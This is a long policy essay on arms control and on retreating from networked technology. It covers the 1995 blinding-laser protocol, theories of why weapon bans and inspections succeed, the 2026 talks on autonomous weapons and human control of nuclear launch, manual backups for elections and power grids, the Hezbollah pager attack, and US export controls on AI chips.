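While the United States was still degrading GPS for civilians, it agreed to give up lasers that blind people, which its own army was about to buy. On October 13, 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against these lasers and attached it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that its members consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. No army was known to have used blinding lasers on any scale, so for most governments the protocol was a decision not to build them.

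In 1982, during the Falklands War, Britain put lasers on warships to dazzle Argentine pilots, but did not use them in action. By 1995 the US Army planned to buy a few dozen rifle-mounted Laser Countermeasure Systems. Soldiers would use them to find and damage enemy gunsights, but the lasers could also blind a person hundreds of metres away. The Chinese state company Norinco was offering foreign buyers the ZM-87, a portable laser whose brochure listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its uses. The Pentagon had resisted a ban for years, but changed its policy in September 1995 and cancelled the Army's system the next month. China reportedly built only 22 ZM-87s before it stopped making them around 2000.

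### What the laser protocol allows

The protocol prohibits the use of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses. Members also may not transfer such lasers to anyone, but they may still develop, make and store them. The protocol does not prohibit blinding people incidentally while using a laser for another military purpose, such as destroying a camera or a gunsight.

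The drafters defined the weapon by its purpose because its power would not have been a reliable guide to whether it would blind. Suppose a one-watt laser's beam widens by one metre per kilometre. At 20 metres the beam is 2 centimetres wide and about 125 times as intense as the usual safety limit for a quarter-second exposure, roughly the time it takes to blink, so it could burn a retina. At one kilometre the beam is a metre wide and its intensity is a twentieth of the limit, so it would only dazzle. A power limit low enough to make every laser safe at close range would have ruled out rangefinders, target markers and dazzlers, which armies wanted to keep.

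Because the ban refers to the naked eye, it also leaves out lasers designed to blind only people looking through binoculars. Binoculars with 50-millimetre lenses can send about 50 times as much light into the eye as an unaided pupil takes in.

Because of these exceptions, the protocol does not cover some reported cases of blinding. American troops in Iraq used green dazzlers to warn drivers at checkpoints, and an accident reportedly left one American soldier blind in one eye. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding some of its sailors with a laser. The protocol also allows the powerful lasers that several armed forces now use or are testing against drones, although these could blind anyone in the way.

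### Why some bans hold

More than 100 countries have joined the protocol, and no government is known to have since set out to blind enemy soldiers with lasers. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared this success with other attempts to restrain weapons, going back to antiquity. They counted an attempt as successful if it changed what states did, even if some cheated or the restraint later collapsed.

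They grouped the conditions for success under two headings. "Desirability" is a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the danger of upsetting a political or military balance. "Feasibility" depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply in practice and tell if others are complying, and how many states must agree.

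| Weapon | Attempted restraint | What happened | Scharre and Lamberth's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbows | Popes banned their use against Christians, most famously in 1139 | Armies adopted them anyway | Too useful |
| Firearms in Japan | The government controlled production from 1607 | Guns stayed marginal for about 250 years | Central control and a warrior class devoted to swords |
| Poison gas | Bans on its use in 1899 and 1925 | Widespread use in the First World War, mostly restraint since | Stigma and fear of retaliation |
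| Submarines and bombers | Limits on which targets they could attack | Restraint collapsed in wartime | Rules that were hard to follow in battle |
| Expanding bullets | Banned in war in 1899 | Many states comply, though police use them | A clear rule that built on an earlier ban |
| Blinding lasers | Banned in 1995 | Restraint so far | A disturbing injury and a narrow rule |

Scharre and Lamberth built on the work of the law professors Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both considered a weapon's effectiveness the most important factor. Watts also found that weapons are harder to ban if military doctors already know how to treat the wounds. That helps explain the revulsion at blinding lasers, because surgeons cannot repair a burnt retina. But Scharre and Lamberth concede that it isn't obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed.

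Two older protocols to the same convention suggest that horrifying injuries are not enough to get a weapon banned when armies value it. One completely bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, which almost no army wanted. The other covers incendiary weapons such as napalm, which cause injuries at least as horrifying as blindness. Armies valued these weapons, so the protocol mainly restricts their use near civilians and does little to protect soldiers.

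Blinding lasers had limited military value. They need a clear line of sight, smoke and fog weaken them, and goggles can block a known wavelength. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot the enemy instead. But low value cannot fully explain the ban, because the American and Chinese armies had already paid to develop these lasers. Lasers have also become much cheaper since 1995, and without a ban some armies would probably have bought blinding lasers.

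The armed forces probably accepted the ban because its narrow wording let them keep rangefinders, dazzlers and lasers for destroying optics. Their later enthusiasm for anti-drone lasers suggests that they were willing to accept some risk of blinding people. Most likely, horror created the demand for a ban, and the weapon's low value and the narrow wording made agreement easy.

This makes the laser protocol a weaker precedent than it first appears. A ban on a weapon that looked valuable beforehand is a fairer test of what makes bans hold.

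Scharre and Lamberth also counted the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) as largely successful. Both have since come under strain. The United States, which belongs to neither treaty, sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending it anti-personnel mines in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, have left the mine treaty. Their governments still thought mines were cruel but had come to think they might need them.

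### What inspectors need to see

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe looked at the problem of checking compliance and scored weapons technologies on two scales. "Distinguishability" is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. "Integration" is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

If the military and civilian versions look alike, states need closer inspection to catch cheating. If the technology is everywhere, inspectors are likely to see secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expected four outcomes:

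| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreements checked mainly from a distance, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone" with few workable agreements, as with cyber weapons |

Long-range missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were on large open pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on missile limits.

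During talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle. A spacecraft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle would never do so.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases, some of them the same technology in different periods, and judged that 23 strongly supported their theory. That count is somewhat generous. Motor vehicles count as strong support because they are in the dead zone and no treaty limits them, but few governments have ever wanted such a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in the dead zone, and it has no inspectors.

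They classed lasers as easy to tell apart and widely used, and expected governments to monitor any agreement with their own intelligence. This fits the laser protocol in that it has no inspectors, but it misses the main difficulty, which is that the protocol distinguishes between military lasers by their designers' intent, something spy satellites cannot detect. The ban has held even though violations would be hard to detect before anyone used the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth explain this better, because states have little reason to cheat over a weapon of low value.

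Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argued that states fail to limit their weapons mainly because the monitoring needed to prove that a state is complying can also make it easier to attack. They found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq sought access to the security services that they suspected of hiding weapons. These services also protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence reportedly used the inspections to eavesdrop on them, and American aircraft bombed some of their buildings in December 1998.

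This conflict hardly arose with blinding lasers. A state that secretly stored a thousand of them could not threaten its neighbours' survival, so nobody had to inspect its depots.

This problem would arise quickly with military AI. Suppose a country has 1,000 drones and has secretly installed forbidden software on ten of them. Inspectors who examine 100 drones at random have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the ten. To reach 95%, they must examine about 260. But if the other drones all run the same permitted software, the first one inspected could reveal how the whole fleet recognises its targets, and therefore how to fool it. The country would give up most of its secrets at the start, while its rival would gain confidence only slowly. The country could also reinstall the forbidden software after the inspectors left.

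### Banning a use and banning a technology

A government can promise not to have a weapon or only promise not to use it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas in war, but many countries kept stocks, and several reserved the right to retaliate with gas. The stocks helped to enforce the ban, because an attacker had to expect gas in return, but they also allowed any country that had them to break the ban almost immediately. Under a ban on possession, a country that cheats has to build the weapon first, which gives others time to notice if they have a way to check.

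Evidence that a state has broken a ban on use comes from the battlefield. Lasers might leave fairly clear evidence, since burnt retinas in a group of soldiers would be hard to explain any other way. A weapon that selects its own targets would often leave no such evidence, because a drone strike causes the same wounds whether a person or a computer chose the target.

Bans on use are especially fragile when they permit a weapon against some targets or in some circumstances. Rules agreed in the 1930s required submarines to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. A submarine that surfaced to do this was an easy target and had no room for the crew, and both sides dropped the rule in the Second World War. A rule that a person must approve each drone strike could fail for a similar reason. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its operator, which gives an advantage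 to drones that can finish the attack alone.

Governments have little choice but to regulate how AI is used in war, because they want the underlying technology for many other purposes. Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industrialisation. Armies use AI to schedule repairs and sort photographs as well as to find targets. Scharre and Lamberth think governments could still restrict particular uses, as they restricted some products of industrial chemistry.

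They suggest several ways around the problem of invisible software. States could limit features that others can see, for instance by banning all small armed drones, with or without AI. The INF Treaty took this approach by banning conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. States could also regulate behaviour that others can observe, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to another vessel, or restrict the chips that advanced AI needs. A ban on small armed drones might have been conceivable in 2022, but Russia and Ukraine have since used them in enormous numbers, and neither would now give them up.

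### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to a UN definition quoted in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some have existed for decades, including naval guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles and Israel's Harpy drone, developed in the late 1980s, which searches for enemy radars and dives into them. The newer worry is cheap weapons that use AI to find and attack people.

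Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on them. Russia voted against. The United States voted in favour, but opposed a similar resolution a year later.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporting states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although Jurist describes some of them as only open to negotiating. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming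 to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings.

The delegates finally agreed to give a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

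Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war assume a human decision. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. That is difficult if the commander launches a weapon without knowing what it will attack, or when. If software mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, there may also be nobody to hold responsible, because a war crime usually requires intent or recklessness. Supporters also want to act before these weapons become too common to regulate.

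Russia replies that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and has argued in earlier talks that autonomous functions can spare civilians by making weapons more accurate. Russia is right that a deliberately indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever weapon is used. But existing law does not settle how much a commander must understand about a weapon before releasing it, or how long it may search on its own. The American argument about accuracy is plausible for some weapons, such as those that attack only radars. That is a reason to exempt those weapons from a ban, but not to leave the others unregulated.

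Defining the weapon is very hard in practice. A broad definition would cover the defensive naval guns, which few navies would give up. In 2018 China said it wanted a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only those that nobody could stop once launched, that killed indiscriminately and that could learn to do more than their makers expected. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would probably hold, as the laser ban has, but would change very little.

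The Red Cross has proposed something in between. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and limit where, when and against what armies may use the rest. This gives negotiators a fairly clear line, since a weapon that recognises only tanks or radars would stay legal. The prohibition would still be much harder to uphold than the laser ban, because weapons that target soldiers are useful, many countries can make them, and a software update can turn a drone that targets tanks into one that targets people.

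Scharre and Lamberth's survey gives some support to the American side of the dispute over binding rules. They found that a rule's legal status made little or no difference to whether states kept it, and that fear of retaliation mattered more. A treaty might still help by changing what armies buy and what their lawyers approve. Which states join is probably more important than whether the rules are binding. Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the convention, where Russia could not block them. States negotiated the treaties on mines and cluster munitions that way, and the United States, Russia and China did not join either treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could stigmatise them, but at first it would mainly bind countries that were not leading their development.

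### Keeping humans in control of nuclear launch

The nuclear powers have found it easier to promise that AI will not decide to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use them, the first time American and Chinese leaders had said so together. Russia had made no equivalent pledge by then.

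The Lima statement is narrower than the earlier pledge by the United States, Britain and France, because it covers the decision itself but not the information that leads to it. Under the Lima statement, a president who had ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still be in control, even if the warning was false and nobody had time to question it. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. The earlier pledge comes closer to protecting that kind of judgement.

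Nobody can check either promise from the outside. Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not observe limits on AI in nuclear command systems. Inspections would create the most severe form of Coe and Vaynman's problem, because to prove that a launch order must pass through a human, a state would have to show a rival how the order travels and where to interrupt it.

The promises may hold anyway, since leaders have good reasons not to hand over the decision to launch. The exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this in the 1980s. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, it would pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a fully automatic version, but a country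 with few missiles or little warning time might choose one.

The following month, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This strengthened the American promise at home but provided no way to verify China's. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia, which have by far the most warheads, voted against it, apparently because they prefer to word their own promises.

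## 2003 to 2024: retreating from networked systems

Election officials were among the first to step back from ordinary computer systems, well before the nuclear powers promised to keep launch decisions away from AI. After Florida's punched ballots led to a dispute over the 2000 presidential election, many American counties bought electronic voting machines. Computer scientists almost immediately warned that hackers could alter the results. In February 2003 Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, became the first in the country to buy electronic machines that print a record for the voter to check.

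Eichensehr included the voting machines among the cases in *Giving Up On Cybersecurity*. They differ in how much the user gave up:

| User | What it did | Main fear | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Naval Academy, 2015 | Resumed teaching navigation by the stars | Loss of GPS | Low-tech redundancy |
| California, 2003 | Ordered paper records for all electronic votes from 2006 | Altered votes | Low-tech redundancy |
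| New Mexico, 2006 | Returned to paper ballots | Altered votes | Rolling back |
| Dick Cheney, 2007 | Had the wireless function of a heart implant disabled | Assassination | Rolling back |
| Russia's Federal Guard Service, 2013 | Ordered typewriters | Electronic spying | Rolling back |
| Apple, 2016 | Refused to write software to unlock an iPhone | Theft or reuse of the software | Not building |

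### Backups on paper and in the sky

The Brennan Center for Justice, a research group in New York, estimated that about 98% of votes in the 2024 election would have a paper record. In 2016, about one vote in five had no paper record. In 2024, Louisiana was the only state where everyone who voted in person still used a machine without paper. Most Americans now mark a paper ballot by hand and feed it into a scanner, which is closer to New Mexico's choice than to Santa Clara's.

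Paper records protect an election only if somebody compares them with the electronic count. Officials can do this without a full recount by checking randomly drawn ballots until the result is clear. In a two-candidate race, a standard audit with at most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong result needs about 6/m² ballots on average, where m is the winner's margin as a share of the vote. That is about 600 ballots for a 10-point margin and 60,000 for a 1-point margin, almost regardless of how many people voted.

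An audit can't catch an error that is already on the paper ballot. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers described in 2020, voting machines printed one incorrect choice on every ballot. Without prompting, only 40% of voters checked the printout, and fewer than 7% reported the error to a poll worker. Voters who mark paper ballots by hand avoid this problem.

Celestial navigation, the Naval Academy's backup for GPS, is much less accurate than GPS. A good navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. It also needs a clear sky and an accurate clock, since a four-second error can put the calculated position off by a nautical mile. The Academy had dropped the subject in the 1990s because of GPS, so the Navy had to retrain people in a skill it had let lapse for nearly 20 years.

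### Going back, or refusing to start

Russia's Federal Guard Service ordered typewriters after Edward Snowden revealed how much electronic communication the United States was intercepting. The head of a German parliamentary inquiry into the same spying said its members had considered using typewriters too. After Chinese hackers stole the US government's records on people who had applied for security clearances, officials temporarily went back to paper application forms. This protected new applicants but not the 22 million people whose records the hackers already had.

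Cheney's decision made sense for a vice president with determined enemies but would be a poor one for most patients, because doctors use the wireless link to spot heart trouble and failing batteries early. In 2017 American regulators announced a security fix for about 465,000 pacemakers that hackers could have reprogrammed from nearby. The maker expected the update to disable about 0.003% of the devices completely, or roughly 14 if every patient received it. Regulators advised patients to discuss the update with their doctors and did not recommend removing the pacemakers.

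Apple's case began when a court ordered it to help the FBI get into an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted software that would remove this limit so a computer could try every code. At about 80 milliseconds per attempt, testing all 10,000 four-digit codes would take less than 14 minutes.

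Apple argued that such software was "too dangerous to create" because hackers might steal it. The government replied that Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it afterwards. But prosecutors in Manhattan alone had about 175 locked iPhones, so Apple would probably have had to keep the software or write it repeatedly. Apple never wrote it, and in March 2016 the FBI dropped the case after paying an outside company, reportedly about $900,000, to break into the phone.

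### Better weapons that are easier to disable

Armed forces find it harder to retreat from networked systems because an enemy may exploit any loss of performance. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2016) argued that the digital links that make a modern military effective also make it vulnerable. An enemy who breaks them can disable many weapons at once.

One of Schneider's examples is the radar that guides the SA-3, an old Soviet anti-aircraft missile. Upgrading the radar from analogue to digital raises the missile's advertised chance of destroying its target from 50% to between 72% and 99%, and the crew needs less training. But the upgrade also gives hackers software and network connections to attack, and a crew trained only on the digital display may not notice a false picture or know how to override it. In 2007 Israeli aircraft bombed a Syrian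 nuclear site without drawing fire, reportedly after a cyberattack on Syria's air defences.

The advertised figures can be used to compare three designs, taking the lower figure for the upgrade and supposing that a radar with a backup can switch to analogue mode when the digital system fails:

| Chance that the enemy disables the digital system | Analogue only | Digital only | Digital with analogue backup |
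|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 72% | 72% |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% | 29% | 59% |

On average, the digital radar is better than the analogue one unless the enemy can disable it more than about 31% of the time. With a backup, it is always better. But these averages understate the danger, because an attacker who finds a flaw in the software may be able to use it against every radar of that type on the same night.

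Schneider recommended a middle position, which the paper calls "digitally-enabled" rather than "digitally-dependent". The armed forces would buy equipment with both digital and manual modes, train crews to work off the network, and plan campaigns that could continue without it. Schneider admitted that this is expensive and takes training time away from the more effective digital methods, but without a manual backup, one intrusion could do a great deal of damage. For example, the F-35 fighter's maintenance system replaced handwritten logs with a network, and a US Navy team testing it broke in unnoticed. A real attacker could ground a whole fleet if it had no manual backup.

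Schneider also thought that digital dependence could start wars. A weaker country would want to attack its opponent's networks early, and the stronger one, knowing this, would want to strike before it lost its networks. Schneider drew an analogy with Japan, which depended on imported oil and attacked Pearl Harbor after an American embargo. The evidence for this part of the argument is thinner. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which fits the prediction that attackers target networks first, but Russia had already decided to invade. In a later academic version, Schneider said only that more centralisation and dependence on data could push states towards instability.

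### Running a power grid by hand

In December 2015 Russian hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut power to about 225,000 customers. Workers went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. Operators were still using the manual controls months later, according to Citron and Eichensehr. Many American grid systems reportedly had no manual controls.

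The attack prompted two American senators, Angus King and Jim Risch, to propose studying older technology for the grid's most important controls. An early version of their bill, in *Senate Report 115-246*, called for evaluating "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built systems and physical controls. Utility Dive described the plan as a study of low-tech redundancies. Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, told Power Magazine that the technology was a "disrupter", a physical barrier that interrupts a cyberattack. A mechanical governor works on the same principle, stopping a turbine from spinning too fast whatever commands the computer sends.

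Congress approved a two-year pilot programme in December 2019. Its task force drew on 35 organisations and produced mostly classifications and guidance, according to the Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022). These included 20 new categories of weakness in industrial control systems, model designs for secure networks, and a searchable table of more than 75 standards. Neither this summary nor Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* lists any test of an analogue or manual control against an attack, so the programme's published work does not answer its sponsors' original question.

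A separate review by the federal energy regulator provides better evidence on manual operation. FERC (2017) examined how eight utilities would restart the grid after a blackout if they had also lost the computers that monitor and control it remotely. All eight said they could, but more slowly and with more people. Crews would have to drive to substations, read the instruments, and report by radio or telephone. The generators that restart a dead grid did not depend on those computers, and plant operators could control the frequency of the current themselves.

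A utility would need 1,200 workers to keep two people at each of 200 substations around the clock in three shifts. The utilities instead planned to send crews only to the most important substations, and to retrain construction and power-line workers to help. FERC's staff also recommended longer-lasting backup power, because substation batteries might run out before a slow manual restart was complete. The utilities worried that a large blackout would overload mobile phone networks.

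FERC's findings are probably optimistic for the industry as a whole. Its staff chose volunteers they considered competent, many with experience of hurricanes or earlier blackouts, and reviewed their plans without switching anything off.

The pilot programme's most lasting product is a strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means designing equipment so that a successful hack can't cause the worst outcomes. It still appears in the 2026 to 2030 plan of CESER, the Energy Department's cybersecurity office. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States*, Culler, Lampe and colleagues (2025) suggest an exercise called a "Day Without Automation". Engineers list everything that depends on digital controls, imagine losing all of it for 24 hours, work out what would fail, and add manual controls where needed.

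The same guide offers states a scoring system for energy grants, with one to three points on each of 12 principles. On planned resilience, a project gets one point if it has no plan for manual operation and three if it has tested one. In one of the guide's examples, the whole system counts for only 5% of a proposal's total score, so the two extra points would be worth about 0.3 out of 100, which is a weak incentive. The guide also suggests that states can make the work a condition of funding.

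### The pagers that exploded

Older technology also has dangers. In 1984 American investigators found Soviet bugs in 16 electric typewriters at US diplomatic offices in Moscow and Leningrad. The bugs detected which letters the typists struck and transmitted them by radio.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, suffered a much worse failure. Israel had been tracking the group's members through their mobile phones. In February 2024 Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, told members to get rid of their phones or lock them away, and the group handed out thousands of new pagers. The retreat was technically sound because a mobile phone constantly sends the network signals that reveal its location, while a basic pager only receives. A pager network broadcasts each message over a wide area, so it doesn't need the recipient's location.

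Israeli intelligence had arranged to supply Hezbollah's pagers, which carried a Taiwanese company's brand. Reuters later reported that each battery pack concealed about six grams of explosive. Hezbollah had put some of the pagers through airport-style scanners without setting off an alarm. On September 17, 2024, Israel detonated the pagers by sending them a message, and the next day it blew up Hezbollah's walkie-talkies. The explosions killed at least 37 people, including children, and injured about 3,000.

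Going back to pagers solved the problem of tracking but made sabotage easier. Few people still buy pagers in bulk, so a large order for a rugged model gave Israel a good opportunity to reach Hezbollah's members and relatively few others. If members had bought ordinary phones one at a time in shops, Israel could have tracked them but would have struggled to sabotage so many phones. The pagers were also newly made, so Hezbollah could not tell from their simple design who had handled them. An organisation that goes back to older equipment needs to know where that equipment came from, and is probably safer using what it already owns than placing a special order.

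The attack also damaged trust in devices that Israel had not touched. Iran's Revolutionary Guards reportedly told their members to stop using any communications equipment while the Guards inspected it. An organisation that has given up phones and no longer trusts its pagers and radios has few options except couriers, who are slow and can be followed.

### What the law could require

Governments have sometimes created the dependence that they later regret. A 2009 US law paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records, and regulations under it reduced Medicare payments to those that did not. By 2016 ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, was forcing some hospitals back to paper charts that their staff seldom used. Eichensehr argued that the law could also encourage a selective retreat, and made several proposals:

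- Regulators of products such as medical devices and cars could require a risk assessment that weighs the benefits of connecting a device against the danger.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which penalises companies for careless handling of customers' data, could widen its idea of reasonable care. A company might then break the law by having no backup, or by connecting something whose risks exceeded its benefits.
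- States could make manufacturers preserve a way to disconnect a product from the internet and explain it to customers.
- Laws could require backups directly, such as regular printouts of hospital patients' allergies, or an ordinary driving licence for anyone who owns a self-driving car.

The risk assessment is the easiest to defend. A $50,000 assessment adds 5 cents to the price of each device if a company sells a million, but $50 if it sells a thousand, so small manufacturers would need a simpler version. Since 2023, American makers of networked medical devices have had to give regulators a plan for dealing with security flaws. The European Union will require a security risk assessment for most connected products from December 2027. Both rules mostly concern how to secure a connection, whereas Eichensehr also wanted companies to consider whether the product should be connected at all.

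The European Commission estimated that its rules would cost companies up to €29 billion and save them €180 billion to €290 billion a year in damage from security incidents. Those figures cover the whole law, including years of software updates, and the savings are much harder to predict than the costs.

A wider standard of care would be more flexible, but companies would find it harder to know what it required. The FTC's cases have mostly concerned basic failures, such as weak passwords. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring a medical laboratory to overhaul its security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. A duty to consider doing without a technology would be even vaguer unless regulators published examples.

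Eichensehr acknowledged that customers might not understand instructions for disconnecting a device. Disconnection can also remove a device's main function, as with a doorbell camera that sends video to its owner's phone. A device reconnected after a year offline will lack that year's security updates. The rule requiring a driving licence would exclude people who cannot drive, who have the most to gain from a self-driving car. Even licence holders would gradually lose the skill if they never drove.

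Most of the cost of the hospital printouts would probably be in training, which a hospital under financial pressure could easily cut while still printing the pages. In an invented example, a hospital with 300 patients prints a page for each of them twice a day, at 5 cents a page, and pays somebody $40 a day to distribute them, for a total of about $26,000 a year. Training 1,000 staff for two hours a year, at $50 an hour, adds $100,000. If the hospital has a 5% chance each year of an attack that costs it $10 million, its expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the backup pays for itself if it prevents about a quarter of the damage.

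Even a hospital with a good paper backup will work badly during a ransomware attack, because staff can look up an allergy on paper but can't use it to replace a scanner or a laboratory system. The health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on American hospitals had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

### From retreat to resilience

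In their later article, Citron and Eichensehr made backups part of a broader strategy of resilience, with measures to prepare for a disruption, keep working during it and recover afterwards. The same measures protect against many causes of disruption, including accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights. A good manual procedure would have helped an airline then, even though the cause was not an attack. Resilience also has the advantage that a country can build it through its own actions, without having to change an enemy's mind as deterrence requires.

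The strategy includes high-tech backups as well as paper. Just before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law to let the government store important data in the cloud, and it soon moved databases to servers abroad. Estonia keeps copies of government records in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, which has legal protections like an ordinary embassy's. Citron and Eichensehr also propose stockpiling clean computers. After North Korean hackers attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, its executives had to communicate on a few old BlackBerry phones found in a storage room.

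Citron and Eichensehr hope that resilience will be less politically divisive than other security policies, because people can support a backup without agreeing on who the enemy is. That is plausible for power grids, but they apply the idea to disinformation as well, where people disagree about what is false and who should decide. Their article describes how the Biden administration closed its Disinformation Governance Board after a campaign against the board and its head.

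Copies of data in other countries survive fires and bombs, but malware can reach them if they are on the same network. In June 2017 the Russian malware NotPetya spread through the shipping company Maersk and wiped all but one of the servers that controlled access to its network, which were supposed to back one another up. The one in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the malware arrived.

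## 2018 to 2026: export controls on AI chips and AI models

Export controls depend on the companies that sell the technology and on whether foreign buyers can find something as good elsewhere. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires US officials to consider foreign competition when they control new technologies, which they did not have to do for encryption in the 1990s.

The act tells the president to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, the officials involved must take three things into account:

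- how far other countries are developing the technology
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States
- how well the controls would limit its spread abroad

Officials must also give the public notice and a chance to comment. The Commerce Department must then require a licence to export the technology to any country under an American embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China. The State Department must propose the same control to the international groups that coordinate export rules. If a group has not adopted the control after three years, American officials may decide whether the United States should keep it on its own.

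Officials have to consider these questions, but they may still control a technology that foreigners already make. The process has also been slow. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on 14 broad fields, including AI, but it never controlled AI as a field. In January 2020 it restricted one narrow product, software for training AI to recognise objects in satellite images. The controls that mattered most to AI companies were on chips, and they began in October 2022 under the act's general licensing powers.

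### Chips designed to fit the rules

Chips are easier to control than knowledge because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan.

Under the October 2022 rule, companies needed a licence to sell China any chip that reached two limits at once. The first limit was a processing score of 4,800. This score, later called total processing performance, is how many trillions of operations the chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 can do 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 624 × 8 = 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for the links that carry data between chips.

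| Chip | Processing score | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | Chinese version, free of licences until 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | Chinese version, free of licences until 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | Chinese version, free of licences until April 2025 |
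| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4.8 | Licences possible since January 2026 |

Nvidia made the A800 and H800 legal to sell in China by slowing the links between chips. This made it harder to combine thousands of chips, but each chip could calculate as fast as the version for American customers. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, partly by writing software that made better use of the slower links.

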